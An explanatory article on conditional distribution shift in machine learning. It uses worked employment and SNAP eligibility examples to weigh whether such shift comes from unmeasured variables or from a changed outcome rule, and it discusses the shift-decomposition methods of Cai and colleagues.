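# Conditional distribution shift caused by unmeasured variables

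## How an unmeasured variable makes outcomes appear to change

In statistics and machine learning, distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build a prediction model and the data to which it is later applied. A model built in one hospital, state or year often loses accuracy in another. One possible reason is that the new setting has more of the cases that were already hard to predict. Another is conditional distribution shift, in which cases with the same recorded details have different outcomes in the new setting. For example, patients with the same chart may fall ill more often, or people of the same age and family situation may be more likely to have a job. This can happen because the relationship between causes and outcomes has changed, or because an unrecorded cause has become more or less common while that relationship has stayed the same.

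A prediction model uses recorded facts about a case, called *features* and written X, to predict an *outcome*, written Y. In a model of employment, X might hold age, sex and marital status, and Y is whether the person is employed. Developers train the model on *source* data and then use it on different data, called the *target*. An *environment* is a place, period or group from which data come. *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009) uses the term dataset shift for any difference in the joint distribution of features and outcomes between training and use. This joint distribution can be written as P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X), where P(X) describes how common each kind of case is and P(Y | X) describes how cases of that kind turn out. A dataset shift must therefore involve a change in P(X), P(Y | X) or both.

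*Covariate shift* is a change in P(X) alone. For example, the target population may have more seventy-year-olds than the source, but a seventy-year-old is equally likely to work in either. *Conditional shift* is a change in P(Y | X), also called concept shift, Y|X shift or real concept drift. Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, illustrate the difference with a reader of property news who is looking for a flat. If the news site changes its editor, the writing style changes, but articles about dwelling houses stay relevant to this reader. Once the reader has bought a home and starts planning holidays, those articles stop being relevant and articles about holiday homes become relevant.

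Covariate shift is a much milder problem than conditional shift. Srivastava, Hashimoto and Liang (2020) point out in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations via Human Annotations* that when P(Y | X) stays the same, the best possible classifier for the training population is also the best possible one for any subpopulation of it, so one model can serve them all. Under conditional shift, the best classifier for the training population may not be the best for every subpopulation.

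### A worked example

Suppose the people in a group have identical recorded features, but the records leave out whether each person has a university degree. In both the source and the target, 80% of those with a degree are employed, compared with 30% of those without one. But 30% of the group have degrees in the source, and 70% do in the target.

The employment rate is 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 30% = 45% in the source and 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 30% = 65% in the target. People with the same recorded features therefore appear 20 percentage points more likely to have a job in the target than in the source.

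A classifier that outputs either "employed" or "not employed" gives everyone in the group the same answer, because it receives the same features for all of them. When trained on the source, where 45% work, it answers "not employed" and is right 55% of the time. In the target, the same answer is right 35% of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

When the features include the degree, the best classifier predicts "employed" for people with a degree and "not employed" for everyone else. In both the source and the target, it is right for 80% of people with a degree and 70% of people without one. Its overall accuracy is 73% in the source and 77% in the target because a larger share of people in the target have a degree.

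| | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Share with a degree | 30% | 70% |
| Employed, with a degree | 80% | 80% |
| Employed, without a degree | 30% | 30% |
| Employed, whole group | 45% | 65% |
| Accuracy of source classifier without the degree variable | 55% | 35% |
| Accuracy of source classifier with it | 73% | 77% |

Developers could instead retrain the model on target data without the degree variable. The retrained model would predict "employed" for everyone, which would be 65% accurate in the target but only 45% accurate in the source, and retraining would require outcome labels from the target. The classifier that includes the degree variable is more accurate in both places and requires no target labels.

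These figures are invented, but Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky produced the same pattern in census records in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023). They withheld education from a model trained on data from West Virginia and applied it to Maryland.

### The general identity

Write U for an *unmeasured variable*, something that affects the outcome but is not among the features. The probability of an outcome given the features is then an average over the values of U:

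P(Y | X) = Σᵤ P(Y | X, U = u) · P(U = u | X)

This is the law of total probability and assumes nothing. The first factor is the full rule, from recorded and unrecorded causes together to the outcome. The factor P(U = u | X) is a mixing weight: among people with these features, how many have each value of U. If the full rule is the same in source (s) and target (t), subtracting one average from the other leaves

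Pₜ(Y | X) − Pₛ(Y | X) = Σᵤ P(Y | X, u) · [Pₜ(u | X) − Pₛ(u | X)]

For a variable with two values, such as having a degree, the sum simplifies to the difference U makes to the outcome times the change in its share among people with the same features. Here that is 50 points × 0.4 = 20 points. No conditional shift appears if U makes no difference to the outcome once X is known, however much its share changes between environments, or if its share at each value of X stays the same, however strongly it affects the outcome.

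The chance of a job given X changes only if the share of people with degrees *given X* changes. Suppose the records do include a school exam result, high or low, and that 90% of high scorers and 10% of low scorers have degrees in both places. The degree alone still determines the chance of a job. If a quarter of the source group and three quarters of the target group are high scorers, the share with degrees again goes from 30% to 70%, and overall employment again goes from 45% to 65%. But 75% of high scorers and 35% of low scorers have jobs in both places. The exam result accounts for the whole change in U, so only covariate shift remains. The source classifier ("employed" for high scorers only) is still the best one based on the exam result, and in this example its accuracy rises from 67.5% to 72.5%.

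The reverse can also happen. Suppose half of each population are high scorers. In the source, 50% of high scorers and 10% of low scorers have degrees, and in the target these percentages are swapped. In both environments, 30% of people have degrees, 45% are employed, and the exam results have the same distribution. But employment falls from 55% to 35% among high scorers and rises from 35% to 55% among low scorers, so the source classifier's accuracy drops from 60% to 40%. Monitoring only the inputs, or only the overall employment rate, would not reveal the change.

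Writers often describe U as a *hidden confounder*, an unmeasured variable that affects both the features and the outcome. Srivastava and colleagues use the example of smoking. Obesity generally predicts heart disease, but smokers tend to be thinner and to have more heart disease, so a model trained on the general population may do badly at a rehabilitation centre full of former smokers. The identity doesn't require U to affect the features. In the degree example, the features could be age and sex, with degrees spread evenly over both. Having a degree would then affect neither feature, but the employment rate would still move by 20 points. Besides confounders, Srivastava and colleagues list mediators (variables through which a feature acts on the outcome) and effect modifiers (variables that alter how strongly a feature affects it) as omitted variables that can make outcomes appear to change.

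In some cases, the causal structure determines which distributions stay fixed when U shifts. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) covers the main arrangements. If U affects the outcome only through the recorded features, P(Y | X) stays fixed. If U affects the outcome and the outcome produces the features, as a disease produces symptoms, P(X | Y) stays fixed, but P(Y | X) generally changes because the same symptom is more likely to come from a disease that has become more common. If U affects both the features and the outcome, all of these distributions can shift at once. The joint distribution of X and Y given U still stays fixed, but this does not help a model that does not receive U.

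All of this assumes that the full rule stays the same, which data on X and Y alone cannot show. The rule could instead change while the mix stays the same. If 30% of people have a degree in both places, but employment rises from 80% to 100% among them and from 30% to 50% among the rest, the group's employment rate again goes from 45% to 65%, and the recorded data are the same as before.

Some variable would always restore a fixed rule, so it isn't enough to say that one exists. Corfield, in *Projection and Projectability*, a chapter of the same 2009 book, observed that a dataset shift may come from mistakenly ignoring some feature of how the data came about, and that only covariate shift would remain if the feature were included. He also noted that the missing feature could be just a tag marking each case as source or target. Given the tag, the rule is fixed by definition, but a learning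 method that treats differently tagged cases as far apart can learn nothing about the target from the source. The explanation is informative only if there is *overlap*, meaning that the values of the variable found in the target also occur in the source. Degrees meet this condition because the source has plenty of people with degrees, and what a model learns from them applies to the target.

### Which changes cost accuracy

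A classifier can still give the best prediction after a conditional shift. In the example, the source classifier predicts "not employed" because fewer than half the group work. The group's employment rate is 30% plus half the share with degrees, so it passes 50% when that share passes 40%. "Not employed" remains the best single prediction until then, after which "employed" is better.

The classifier's accuracy changes whenever the probability of employment changes, even if the probability doesn't cross the decision threshold. If 38% of the target group had degrees, employment would be 49% and accuracy would fall from 55% to 51%. No classifier using the same features could do better, so retraining would not help. If only 10% had degrees, employment would be 35%, and the conditional shift would raise accuracy to 65%. Retraining can avoid a loss only to the extent that the probability has crossed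 the threshold. Gama and colleagues similarly write that only changes affecting the prediction decision require adaptation.

Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023), measure the avoidable part of the error with relative regret, which is the source model's error on the target divided by the error of the best model of the same type for the target, minus one. When 38% of people in the target have degrees, relative regret is 0.49 / 0.49 − 1 = 0. When 70% do, it is 0.65 / 0.35 − 1, or about 86%. Because the best model uses the same features as the source model, relative regret does not count the further gain in accuracy, from 65% to 77%, that adding the degree variable would bring.

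The threshold matters only for yes-or-no answers. When people use the probability itself, for instance to set an insurance premium, every change in the true probability adds error. If the true probability is 65%, a model that reports 45% has an expected squared error 0.04 higher than one that reports 65%. This excess is the square of the gap between the reported and true probabilities, so it reaches zero only when the gap does.

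### Splitting a loss of accuracy

In practice, a fall in accuracy usually comes from both covariate and conditional shift. A method for dividing the fall between them is called a *shift decomposition*. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) connects this idea to the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition of 1973, which divides a disparity into the effects of covariate shifts and outcome shifts.

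*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) gives the simplest form, which splits the change in error into two parts. The covariate part is the change in error when the features move from source to target while the source's outcomes are held fixed. The outcome part is the further change when the target's outcomes replace the source's. However, the source's outcomes can't always be held fixed. If the target contains people over 75 and the source has none, the source has no employment rate for people over 75. In *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, Chen and Xia (2026) prove that a conditional probability is unique only for feature values that occur in its own distribution, so the size of a conditional shift averaged over other feature values is arbitrary.

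Cai and colleagues deal with this by comparing outcomes only where both environments have cases. They define a third, fictitious population, the *shared distribution*, which gives weight to feature values that are common in both places and little to those that are rare in either. If p(x) and q(x) are the densities of the features in source and target, the shared density is proportional to p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)). The change in error from source to target then breaks into three steps:

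- from the source's features to the shared ones, with the source's outcomes;
- from the source's outcomes to the target's, on the shared features;
- from the shared features to the target's, with the target's outcomes.

Only the middle step measures conditional shift, while the outer two measure covariate shift. The three steps add up exactly to the total because each begins where the previous one ended.

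The shared population is hypothetical and cannot be sampled directly, so Cai and colleagues reweight the source and target samples. They pool the feature records from both environments, in equal numbers in the simplest case, and train an auxiliary classifier to estimate π(x), the probability that a case with features x comes from the target. By Bayes' rule π(x) = q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)), which is, up to a constant, the factor that converts the source's density into the shared one. Each source case therefore gets weight π(x) and each target case gets 1 − π(x). A source case gets more weight the more likely its features are to come from the target, and almost none if they occur only in the source. (Unequal samples require a correction for their sizes.) The weighted average of the model's errors on source cases estimates its error on the shared features under the source's outcomes, and the weighted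 average on target cases does the same for the target's. Training the classifier requires no outcomes, and the target needs only enough labelled cases to evaluate a model, which may be far fewer than training one requires.

The degree example is simple for this method because everyone has the same features. The auxiliary classifier therefore returns one half for every case, all weights are equal, and the shared population is the same as both of the others. The covariate steps contribute nothing to the rise in error from 45% to 65%, so all of it is conditional shift.

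The example can be extended with a second age group, people over 75, of whom 5% work in both counties. The source is now a retirement county, where three quarters of the people are over 75 and the rest belong to the group above. The target is a commuter county with those proportions reversed. The source classifier predicts "not employed" for everybody, and its error is 15% in the source and 50% in the target. The auxiliary classifier gives the younger group a probability of 0.75 of coming from the target and the older group 0.25. Weighting the samples accordingly makes each of them half young and half old.

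| Population | Outcomes | Error | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source features | source | 15% | |
| Shared features | source | 25% | +10 |
| Shared features | target | 35% | +10 |
| Target features | target | 50% | +15 |

Of the 35 points lost, 25 come from the target having more people whose employment is hard to predict, and 10 come from the change in the employment rate among the younger group. That rate changes by 20 points, but the loss is only 10 because the younger group makes up half of the shared population. If the two counties exchanged their age mixes, the classifier's overall accuracy would rise from 65% to 80%, but the outcome step would still show a loss of 10 points.

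Each step suggests a different remedy. When the move from source to shared features causes the loss, Cai and colleagues propose reweighting the training data, which already contain the difficult cases. When the move to the target's features causes it, they propose collecting more cases of the kind the source lacked. When the outcomes cause it, the developers need new labels from the target, or new features. They tested the remedies for feature shifts on an employment model trained only on people aged 25 or younger and applied to the general population. The method attributed 17.2 points of the loss to the move from shared to target features and almost none to the outcome step. Retraining on more people of all ages raised accuracy on the general population from 66% to 73%. When the training data instead over-represented the young, the steps accounted for 2.0, 0.3 and 5.2 points, and reweighting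 alone raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

The method's outcome step makes no comparison where the source has no cases. If the employment rule for older people had also differed between the two populations, the method would have counted that difference in the last covariate step, with no sign of it in the results. The decomposition is not valid if the environments share no feature values. The choice of shared distribution is a convention, although Cai and colleagues found that their qualitative conclusions changed little under other choices. The outcome step averages errors, so gains for some people can cancel losses for others.

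Chen and Xia propose a measure that is defined even when the source and target feature values don't overlap. They pair source cases with nearby target cases and average the difference in outcomes within pairs. To choose the pairs, they use entropic optimal transport, a technique for finding the pairing with the least total distance. Because the paired cases no longer have identical features, the measure can be above zero even when the outcome rule is the same in both places.

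Cai and colleagues also let the analyst run the decomposition on variables that the model does not use. In the single-group example, where the classifier answers "not employed" for everyone, the analyst can include the degree along with the recorded features. The classifier is wrong about 80% of people with a degree and 30% of those without, in both places, so the outcome step is now zero. Half of the shared population are graduates, so the error on it is 55%. The 20 points previously attributed to conditional shift are now attributed to covariate shift, 10 between the source and the shared population and 10 between the shared population and the target. Adding the degree to the analysis changes this attribution but not the model or its 35% accuracy in the target. If the rule itself had changed instead, with graduates staying at 30% of the population and every employment rate rising by 20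 points, the same procedure would have left all 20 points in the outcome step.

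## The view that the change comes from variables the model never sees

A shift decomposition measures conditional shift but does not explain it. On one view, employment depends on the same factors in the same way in Maryland and West Virginia, but the two states' residents differ in at least one factor that the developers did not give the model.

### Hidden contexts

Machine-learning researchers had a version of this idea by the 1990s. In *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts*, Widmer and Kubat (1996) studied programs that classify a stream of examples one by one and receive the correct answer after each guess. They observed that the correct answer may depend on a *hidden context*, so the answer for the same visible example can change when the context does. They point out that mild weather means something different in Siberia than in Central Africa, and that Beatles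 fans and Depeche Mode fans had different ideas of a fashionable haircut.

Kubat had encountered the problem in a system that learned which computers in a cluster were overloaded and should pass jobs to others. Whether a computer is overloaded depends on its workload, meaning how often its jobs use the disk and how much processor time and memory they need, but the system received only the lengths of the processor and disk queues. The same queue lengths could therefore indicate overload under one workload and not under another. Here the queue lengths are the features X, overload is the outcome Y, and the workload is the unmeasured variable U.

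Widmer and Kubat's FLORA programs learn from a window of recent examples and discard the rest, without trying to measure the hidden context. FLORA2 cuts the window by a fifth when signs such as falling accuracy suggest that the context has changed. FLORA3 also stores its old rules and checks whether one of them fits again. Storing old rules helps only if old contexts come back and make those rules right again, which amounts to assuming that a fixed rule links the visible and hidden causes to the answer. A learner needs some regularity of this sort because, as Widmer and Kubat note, no program can keep up with unrestricted changes, such as the correct answer switching at random between always yes and always no.

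### The argument in steps

Liu and colleagues and Reddy and colleagues apply the idea to tables of data from different places. Their argument runs as follows.

1. Outcomes have more causes than any table contains. Reddy and colleagues mention limits on data collection, privacy constraints and measurement errors as reasons. Liu and colleagues give the example of a disease that depends on lifestyle and socioeconomic status, which health data may omit.
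2. The missing causes are not equally common everywhere. Income, for instance, depends on economic and political conditions that vary from state to state.
3. A model without these causes learns the average outcome over the source's mix of them, and another place has another mix.
4. If the table contained all the causes, the distribution of features and outcomes given those causes would be the same in every place. Reddy and colleagues call this *stable confounding shift*.

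A census form doesn't cover everything that affects a person's income, but the stability of the full rule is disputable. Reddy and colleagues assume it without testing it. In their causal diagram, the environment affects features and outcomes only through U, so once U is known, knowing which state a person lives in doesn't help predict their income.

They argue that this view explains two surprising findings from earlier benchmark studies. Ordinary training on pooled data often does about as well in new places as methods designed for distribution shift, and models that receive every available variable do better there than models that receive only the causes of the outcome. Many of the specialised methods look for a relationship between features and outcome that holds in every environment, so they have little to find if U changes that relationship from one environment to the next. A variable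 that does not cause the outcome can still carry information about U. Dental visits, for example, do not prevent heart disease but may reveal something about a patient's income and habits.

In the 2026 conference version, Reddy and colleagues attribute both findings to hidden confounding. In *When Shifts Happen*, the same team's slides, Abbavaram, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues write without qualification, "Hidden confounding shift is the reason". The team's measurements on real datasets show several types of shift at once, but a changed rule could also produce that pattern.

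A hidden confounder can also reverse the relationship that a model learns. Suppose that patients in three hospitals have illnesses of severity 1, 2 and 3, and that doctors give sicker patients more of a drug, so the average doses are also 1, 2 and 3. A patient's recovery score is 10 plus the dose minus twice the severity, so the average scores are 9, 8 and 7. Within each hospital, an extra unit of the drug raises the score by one point. But if doses vary little within hospitals, a model that receives only the dose learns that an extra unit lowers the score by about one point. If a patient in the first hospital has their dose raised from 1 to 2, the model predicts that their score will fall from 9 to 8, when it would rise to 10. Reddy and colleagues simulated a reversal of this kind. Plain linear regression learned the wrong direction, and three methods designed to generalise to new environments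 behaved similarly.

### Why tables more than pictures

Liu and colleagues expect conditional shift to be more common in tables than in images or text. A person usually labels a photograph by looking at it, so the picture contains the information the labeller used, and a picture of a dog would get the same label in any country. Strong conditional shift is then unlikely unless the labels contain many errors. By contrast, employers, local prices, family connections and much else determine a person's income, and a census record covers only some of them.

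This argument depends on what determines the outcome. It applies to a model that predicts from a scan whether a patient will survive the year, as well as to one that uses a table, because the scan does not contain everything that affects survival.

*Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) applies the missing-variable argument to language models. A variable may be missing because it lies outside the text, such as a characteristic of the person who wrote or labelled it, or because the model loses it when converting the text into numbers. As in the work on tabular data, Lin and colleagues assume that the expected error is stable once all the variables are known, and that source and target overlap. They derive a limit on how far the missing variables can distort an estimate of the model's performance in the target. The limit is zero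 if those variables explain none of the model's error, or if they do not differ between source and target beyond what the model already captures.

### How often outcomes shift

Liu and colleagues applied Cai and colleagues' decomposition to models moved between US states, cities and years. In 169 source-target pairs where accuracy fell by more than 8 points, conditional shift accounted for over half of the loss in 87.2% of pairs and over 60% in 70.2%. *On the Need of a Modeling Language for Distribution Shifts*, the July 2024 revision of the same work by Liu, Wang and colleagues, compared 60,000 method configurations on five tabular datasets and again found that conditional shift was the most common kind.

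The 169 pairs all have large losses, so the percentages don't measure how common conditional shift is among all uses of a model in a new place. They also don't show what causes it. Liu and colleagues wrote "we conjecture" when they attributed the prevalence to missing features. In the talk *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, Namkoong, one of the four researchers, calls the prevalence of conditional shift itself an "initial conjecture" and offers the 169 pairs as evidence for it. The talk has no comparable count for the missing-variable explanation.

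The share of the loss due to conditional shift varied a great deal between settings. When the researchers moved a model of taxi trips from New York to Bogotá, it lost 16.1 points, all of them due to conditional shift. A model of public health insurance coverage lost 6.4 points between 2010 and 2017, and conditional shift accounted for 13% of that. Covariate shift was prominent only in changes over time. A defender of the missing-variable view can plausibly say that hidden conditions changed less in seven years than they differ between New York and Bogotá, but the researchers did not measure those conditions.

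Liu and colleagues also created a shift within California by making one sample mostly young and the other mostly old. The decomposition attributed none of the resulting loss of 11.2 points to conditional shift, and they took this to confirm that unobserved economic factors are fairly consistent within a state. But age was among the features and both samples came from the same population, so people with the same features had the same distribution of outcomes by construction. The result is a check on the decomposition and provides little evidence about hidden economic factors.

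### Three kinds of omission

Whether adding a missing variable can help depends on what kind of variable it is. Reddy and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4o to suggest hidden confounders for several benchmark datasets. Its suggestions are not findings, but they include examples of traits of the individual, facts about the place or time, and differences in how things are recorded.

Traits of the individual include the degree in the earlier example, a student's motivation, whether a diabetic patient takes the prescribed medicine, and whether a child lives in an old house with lead paint. Such traits vary within every place, so overlap is usually good. A hospital in one state has some patients who take their medicine and some who don't, so a model given this information can learn its effect from that state alone and apply it in another.

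Facts about the place or time include the quality of teaching at a school, the infection rate in an intensive-care unit, and a state's policy on food stamps, a US benefit that helps poor households buy food. Widmer and Kubat's seasons and workloads are also facts of this kind. Everybody in the same place at the same time shares the value, so in data from a single state at one time, a column for food-stamp policy would have the same entry in every row, and a model couldn't learn the policy's effect. With data from only a few states, the column would work much like Corfield's tag, which marks where a case came from but doesn't help a model predict outcomes anywhere new.

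Combining the fact with an individual feature can sometimes solve this. Suppose that one state gives food stamps to households with incomes below $30,000 and another to those below $40,000. A household with $35,000 qualifies only in the second state. If the features include the household's income minus the local limit, one rule works in both states: the household qualifies if the difference is negative. A model trained in the first state could then be right in the second. Similarly, whether the weather counts as mild could be predicted from the difference between the day's temperature and what is normal for the place and season. But it would be just as natural to say that the two states have different rules. For facts about a place, a missing variable and a changed rule can be two descriptions of the same thing.

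Differences in how things are recorded make identical records describe different cases. *A Framework for Generating Data to Simulate Changing Environments* gives illumination in image recognition and accents in speech recognition as examples of hidden contexts. GPT-4o's suggestions included the equipment in schools that use ASSISTments, an online learning tool. One feature in the ASSISTments data is the time before a student's first response. A long delay may mean a hesitant student at one school and a slow internet connection at another. Adding the connection type as a feature could help, but so could measuring the delay without the connection time, which would require no new variable.

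Unmeasured variables can also affect how the outcome is recorded. People with poor access to healthcare are less likely to be diagnosed with diabetes, so some who have the disease count as healthy in the data. Adding access to healthcare would help a model predict who has a diagnosis, but it would also lead the model to assign a lower risk to ill people who never see a doctor.

### What the view predicts

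If a missing variable caused the conditional shift, adding that variable to the features should shrink the shift. A theorem by Reddy and colleagues extends this prediction, under their assumptions, to variables that only carry information about the missing one. The view also predicts the size of the shift. In the degree example, people with a degree are 50 percentage points more likely to have a job, and 30% of the source group have one. Employment should be 10 points higher than in the source if 50% of the target group have degrees, and 5 points lower if 20% do. Developers could make these forecasts before seeing any employment data from the target.

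Adding the missing variable should improve accuracy only in targets where people differ on that variable from people in the training population with the same recorded features. Namkoong attributes a California income model's poor performance in Puerto Rico to a missing language variable. If this is right, adding that variable should help little in a state whose residents speak English about as well as comparable Californians. A variable that improved accuracy by the same amount everywhere would be a useful predictor, but its absence would not explain why the model did worse in one place than in another.

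The learning algorithm should make little difference to this pattern, because the information is missing from the data. Logistic regression, decision trees and neural networks should all gain from the added variable. If only one of them did, the explanation would more likely lie in that algorithm. The exception is an algorithm that cannot represent the variable's effect. For example, a linear model that receives a household's income and a 0-or-1 code for its state cannot learn that income matters more in one state than in another.

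To test this view, researchers have to say which variable is missing, and a decomposition does not identify it. Cai and colleagues use subject knowledge to identify it. Liu and colleagues also search for the groups whose outcomes differ most between source and target, which can suggest what to look for. Choosing the variable in advance matters because someone who tries dozens will probably find one that shrinks the shift by chance.

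The prediction fails if the named variable affects the outcome, differs between the two places and has good overlap, but adding it does not shrink the conditional shift. A defender can reply that a different variable was missing. This makes the general claim that some variable is missing very hard to refute, especially as Reddy and colleagues hold that no finite set of recorded variables can fully resolve the ambiguity that hidden confounders create. A claim about a particular variable can be shown to be wrong, and if the most plausible candidates failed one after another, a change in the rule itself would become the more likely explanation.

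## The view that the outcome rule itself has changed

On the rival view, two people can be alike in every respect, recorded or not, and still have different outcomes because they live in different places or at different times. If rents rise, a family may no longer be able to afford a two-bedroom flat on the same salary. In 2017 the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association lowered their threshold for high blood pressure from a systolic reading of 140 to 130, so a patient with a reading of 135 went from healthy to hypertensive with no change in their body. A model trained on older records would still classify this patient as healthy, and further tests of the patient would not correct the error. Cai and colleagues name changes in measurement error and in people's behaviour as causes of conditional shift, alongside unrecorded confounders.

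*Causal Discovery from Changes* (2013) formalizes this idea. Its causal models consist of a diagram of which variables directly affect which, plus a set of probabilities for each variable's values given its direct causes. A mechanism change at one variable replaces that variable's probabilities and leaves the others unchanged. The outcome is one of the variables in the diagram, so its mechanism can change too. Nothing in the theory makes this less likely than a change in the mechanism behind a hidden cause.

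On both views, the relationship between recorded features and outcomes changes from source to target, but the views differ on where the change began. *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* (2026) distinguishes an *intrinsic* shift, which is a change in a variable's distribution given all its causes, from an *observed* shift, which is a change that appears in the recorded variables after averaging over the hidden ones. On the missing-variable view, the intrinsic shift is in U and the outcome shows only an observed shift, whereas on the rival view the outcome itself has an intrinsic shift.

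### One household in two states

The view that the outcome rule has changed is easiest to check where the rule is written down, as it is for the US Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), formerly food stamps. Under the general test set by the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), a household's gross income, before deductions, must be within 130% of the federal poverty level, and its net income, after deductions, within 100%. Households with an elderly or disabled member have to meet only the net limit. States can raise the gross limit by linking SNAP to another welfare programme, an option called broad-based categorical eligibility. USDA's *Broad-Based Categorical Eligibility* (2026), a chart of the rules as of June 2026, lists a gross limit of 130% in Ohio, 165% in Texas and Illinois, and 200% in West Virginia and 26 other states. Neither Ohio nor West Virginia limits a household's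 savings.

A parent with two children might earn $3,300 a month and pay $400 for childcare and $1,500 for rent and utilities. USDA's *SNAP* (2026), the memo with the figures for October 2026 to September 2027, lists a gross income limit of $2,960 for three people. The family is over that limit, so it gets no SNAP benefits in Ohio. West Virginia's limit is about $4,550, so the family would be well under it there.

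USDA's formula then subtracts a fifth of the earnings ($660), a standard deduction ($217), the childcare costs, and the part of the housing costs that exceeds half of what is left ($488.50), leaving a net income of $1,534.50. The benefit is the maximum for three people, $808, less 30% of net income, or $347 a month. A family in Ohio and a family in West Virginia could have the same records and the same life history, yet only one would receive the $347, and interviewing the parents wouldn't explain why.

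The rule also changes over time. The gross income limit for three people was $2,888 a month until the end of September 2026, so an Ohio family with $2,920 a month failed the test in September and passed it in October. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a 2025 federal law, changed SNAP's work requirements and the eligibility of non-citizens. According to NPR's *A proposed rule to cut 6 million people off SNAP* (2026), the number of participants fell from 41 million to 35 million in a year, after the federal cuts and changes of 2025. USDA now proposes to restrict the states' option as well, and estimates that 6.3 million people would lose benefits because their income or assets exceed the usual limits. If USDA adopts the proposal and West Virginia goes back to 130%, the family there will lose its $347 even though its circumstances are the same. A model trained on today's West Virginia records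 would still predict that the family qualifies.

A defender of the missing-variable view can answer that the state's income limit is itself an unrecorded cause of the outcome. Reddy and colleagues describe the same dataset both ways. They first attribute differences in food-stamp receipt between states to the states' different eligibility rules, and later list state economic policies among the possible hidden confounders.

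### A new variant

In medicine, the disease itself may change. Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2026), in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, give the example of a new virus variant with new risk factors, which would make a model of disease progression less accurate. They also mention mutations whose relevance to a disease differs by ancestry. They describe both examples as changes in the relationship between features and outcome.

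Lyu and colleagues' method, SGShift, keeps the source model and fits a correction to it using labelled target data. A penalty on the size of the correction pushes most of its terms to zero, so the remaining features are those whose link to the outcome appears to have changed. Another version guards against false discoveries by giving each feature a synthetic copy, which has the same correlations with the other features but no connection to the outcome. A feature counts as shifted only if it does clearly better than its copy. In COVID-19 data, they found that respiratory failure had a weaker association with hospitalisation after the Omicron variant arrived.

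This finding shows where the change occurred but not why. Omicron may cause a different illness, in which case the rule for a given infected patient has changed. But by the time Omicron spread, more people had been vaccinated or previously infected, and immunity also affects how ill a patient becomes. Both the variant and the patient's immunity are unmeasured variables if the records omit them. A model with vaccination and infection histories could have learned the effect of immunity from older data, because some patients already had immunity before Omicron. Older data would have contained no Omicron cases, even if they had recorded the variant.

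### Every changed rule has a hidden-variable description

Suppose that the rule really has changed, and write Pₛ(Y | X) for the outcome probabilities in the source and Pₜ(Y | X) for those in the target. Now let U be the name of the environment, like Corfield's source-or-target tag, so that U = s for every source case and U = t for every target case, and define

P(Y | X, U = s) = Pₛ(Y | X)  and  P(Y | X, U = t) = Pₜ(Y | X)

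This single rule holds in both places. The whole change comes from the mixing weights in the general identity, which go from 1 and 0 to 0 and 1. Because the construction uses no facts about the world, it can just as easily turn a new law, a new virus or a clerical error into a "shift in a hidden variable".

A less obvious construction even has overlap. For the group whose employment rate was 45% in the source and 65% in the target, U could be "will have a job". In both places, everyone with U = yes works and everyone with U = no does not, so the rule is stable. The share with U = yes rises from 45% to 65%, and both values occur in the source. The same construction can explain any conditional shift, because U is the outcome itself.

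Researchers who study causal diagrams have met the same problem. *Context-Specific Causal Graph Discovery with Unobserved Contexts* (2025) distinguishes *physical* from *descriptive* changes, and SNAP's savings rules can illustrate the difference. Indiana limits savings to $5,000 and Ohio has no limit, so savings affect eligibility in Indiana but not in Ohio, which is a physical difference. Savings would also seem to have no effect in an Indiana town where every household has less than $5,000, but this difference is descriptive because it arises only from the fact that no household there reaches the limit. An analyst can always define a context variable that makes every change physical, here a marker for savings below $5,000, so the existence of such a variable is not evidence for either view. *Detecting and Measuring Confounding Using Causal Mechanism Shifts* (2024) makes the related point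 that context variables, also called policy, regime, domain or environment variables, are of little use unless the analyst restricts how mechanisms may change from one context to another.

Conversely, anyone who leaves U out can describe a shift in U as a changed rule, so no amount of data on the recorded features and outcomes alone can distinguish the two descriptions.

Data on more variables and more environments can give indirect evidence about whether the outcome rule or a hidden variable changed. A new income limit for SNAP would alter who receives food assistance but leave the relationship between education and employment much as it was. A hidden difference in local prosperity would probably disturb many relationships at once. *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* uses this contrast. When the observed relationships for two variables change together across many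 pairs of environments, a hidden cause that affects both is a likely explanation. This inference assumes that mechanisms change rarely and separately. If both variables' mechanisms changed in every environment, the fact that they changed together would not be evidence of a hidden cause.

### What gives the missing-variable claim content

A hidden variable U that only relabels the environment cannot help a model predict, because the source data contain no cases from the target environment (U = t). The claim that a variable was missing has factual content and can help a developer if it meets four conditions.

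1. Somebody names the variable. "Something about the local economy" fits any result.
2. Developers can measure it before the outcome occurs. This rules out "will have a job".
3. It varies within the source. Otherwise the source data cannot show what difference it makes.
4. It overlaps with the target, so that the target's values also occur in the source, among cases with similar recorded features.

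Strictly, the third condition follows from the fourth. If the variable had a single value in the source and the target contained no others, it would be the same in both and could not explain a difference between them. The third is still worth checking separately, because developers can do so with the source data alone, before they know where they will use the model.

| Candidate variable | Named | Known before the outcome | Varies in the source | Overlaps with the target |
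|---|---|---|---|---|
| University degree, from West Virginia to Maryland | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| "Will have a job" | yes | no | yes | yes |
| State's name, from Ohio to West Virginia | yes | yes | no | no |
| State's name, from ten other states to West Virginia | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Income limit, from Ohio to West Virginia | yes | yes | no | no |
| Income limit, from Ohio, Texas and California to West Virginia | yes | yes | yes | yes |
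| Virus variant, from before Omicron to after | yes | yes | yes | no |

Ohio's records contain only the 130% income limit, so West Virginia's rule is new to a model trained on them alone. It is no longer new once the training data include California's 200% limit. Whether a difference between two states counts as a changed rule or a missing variable therefore depends partly on the training data, even though the law is the same in either case.

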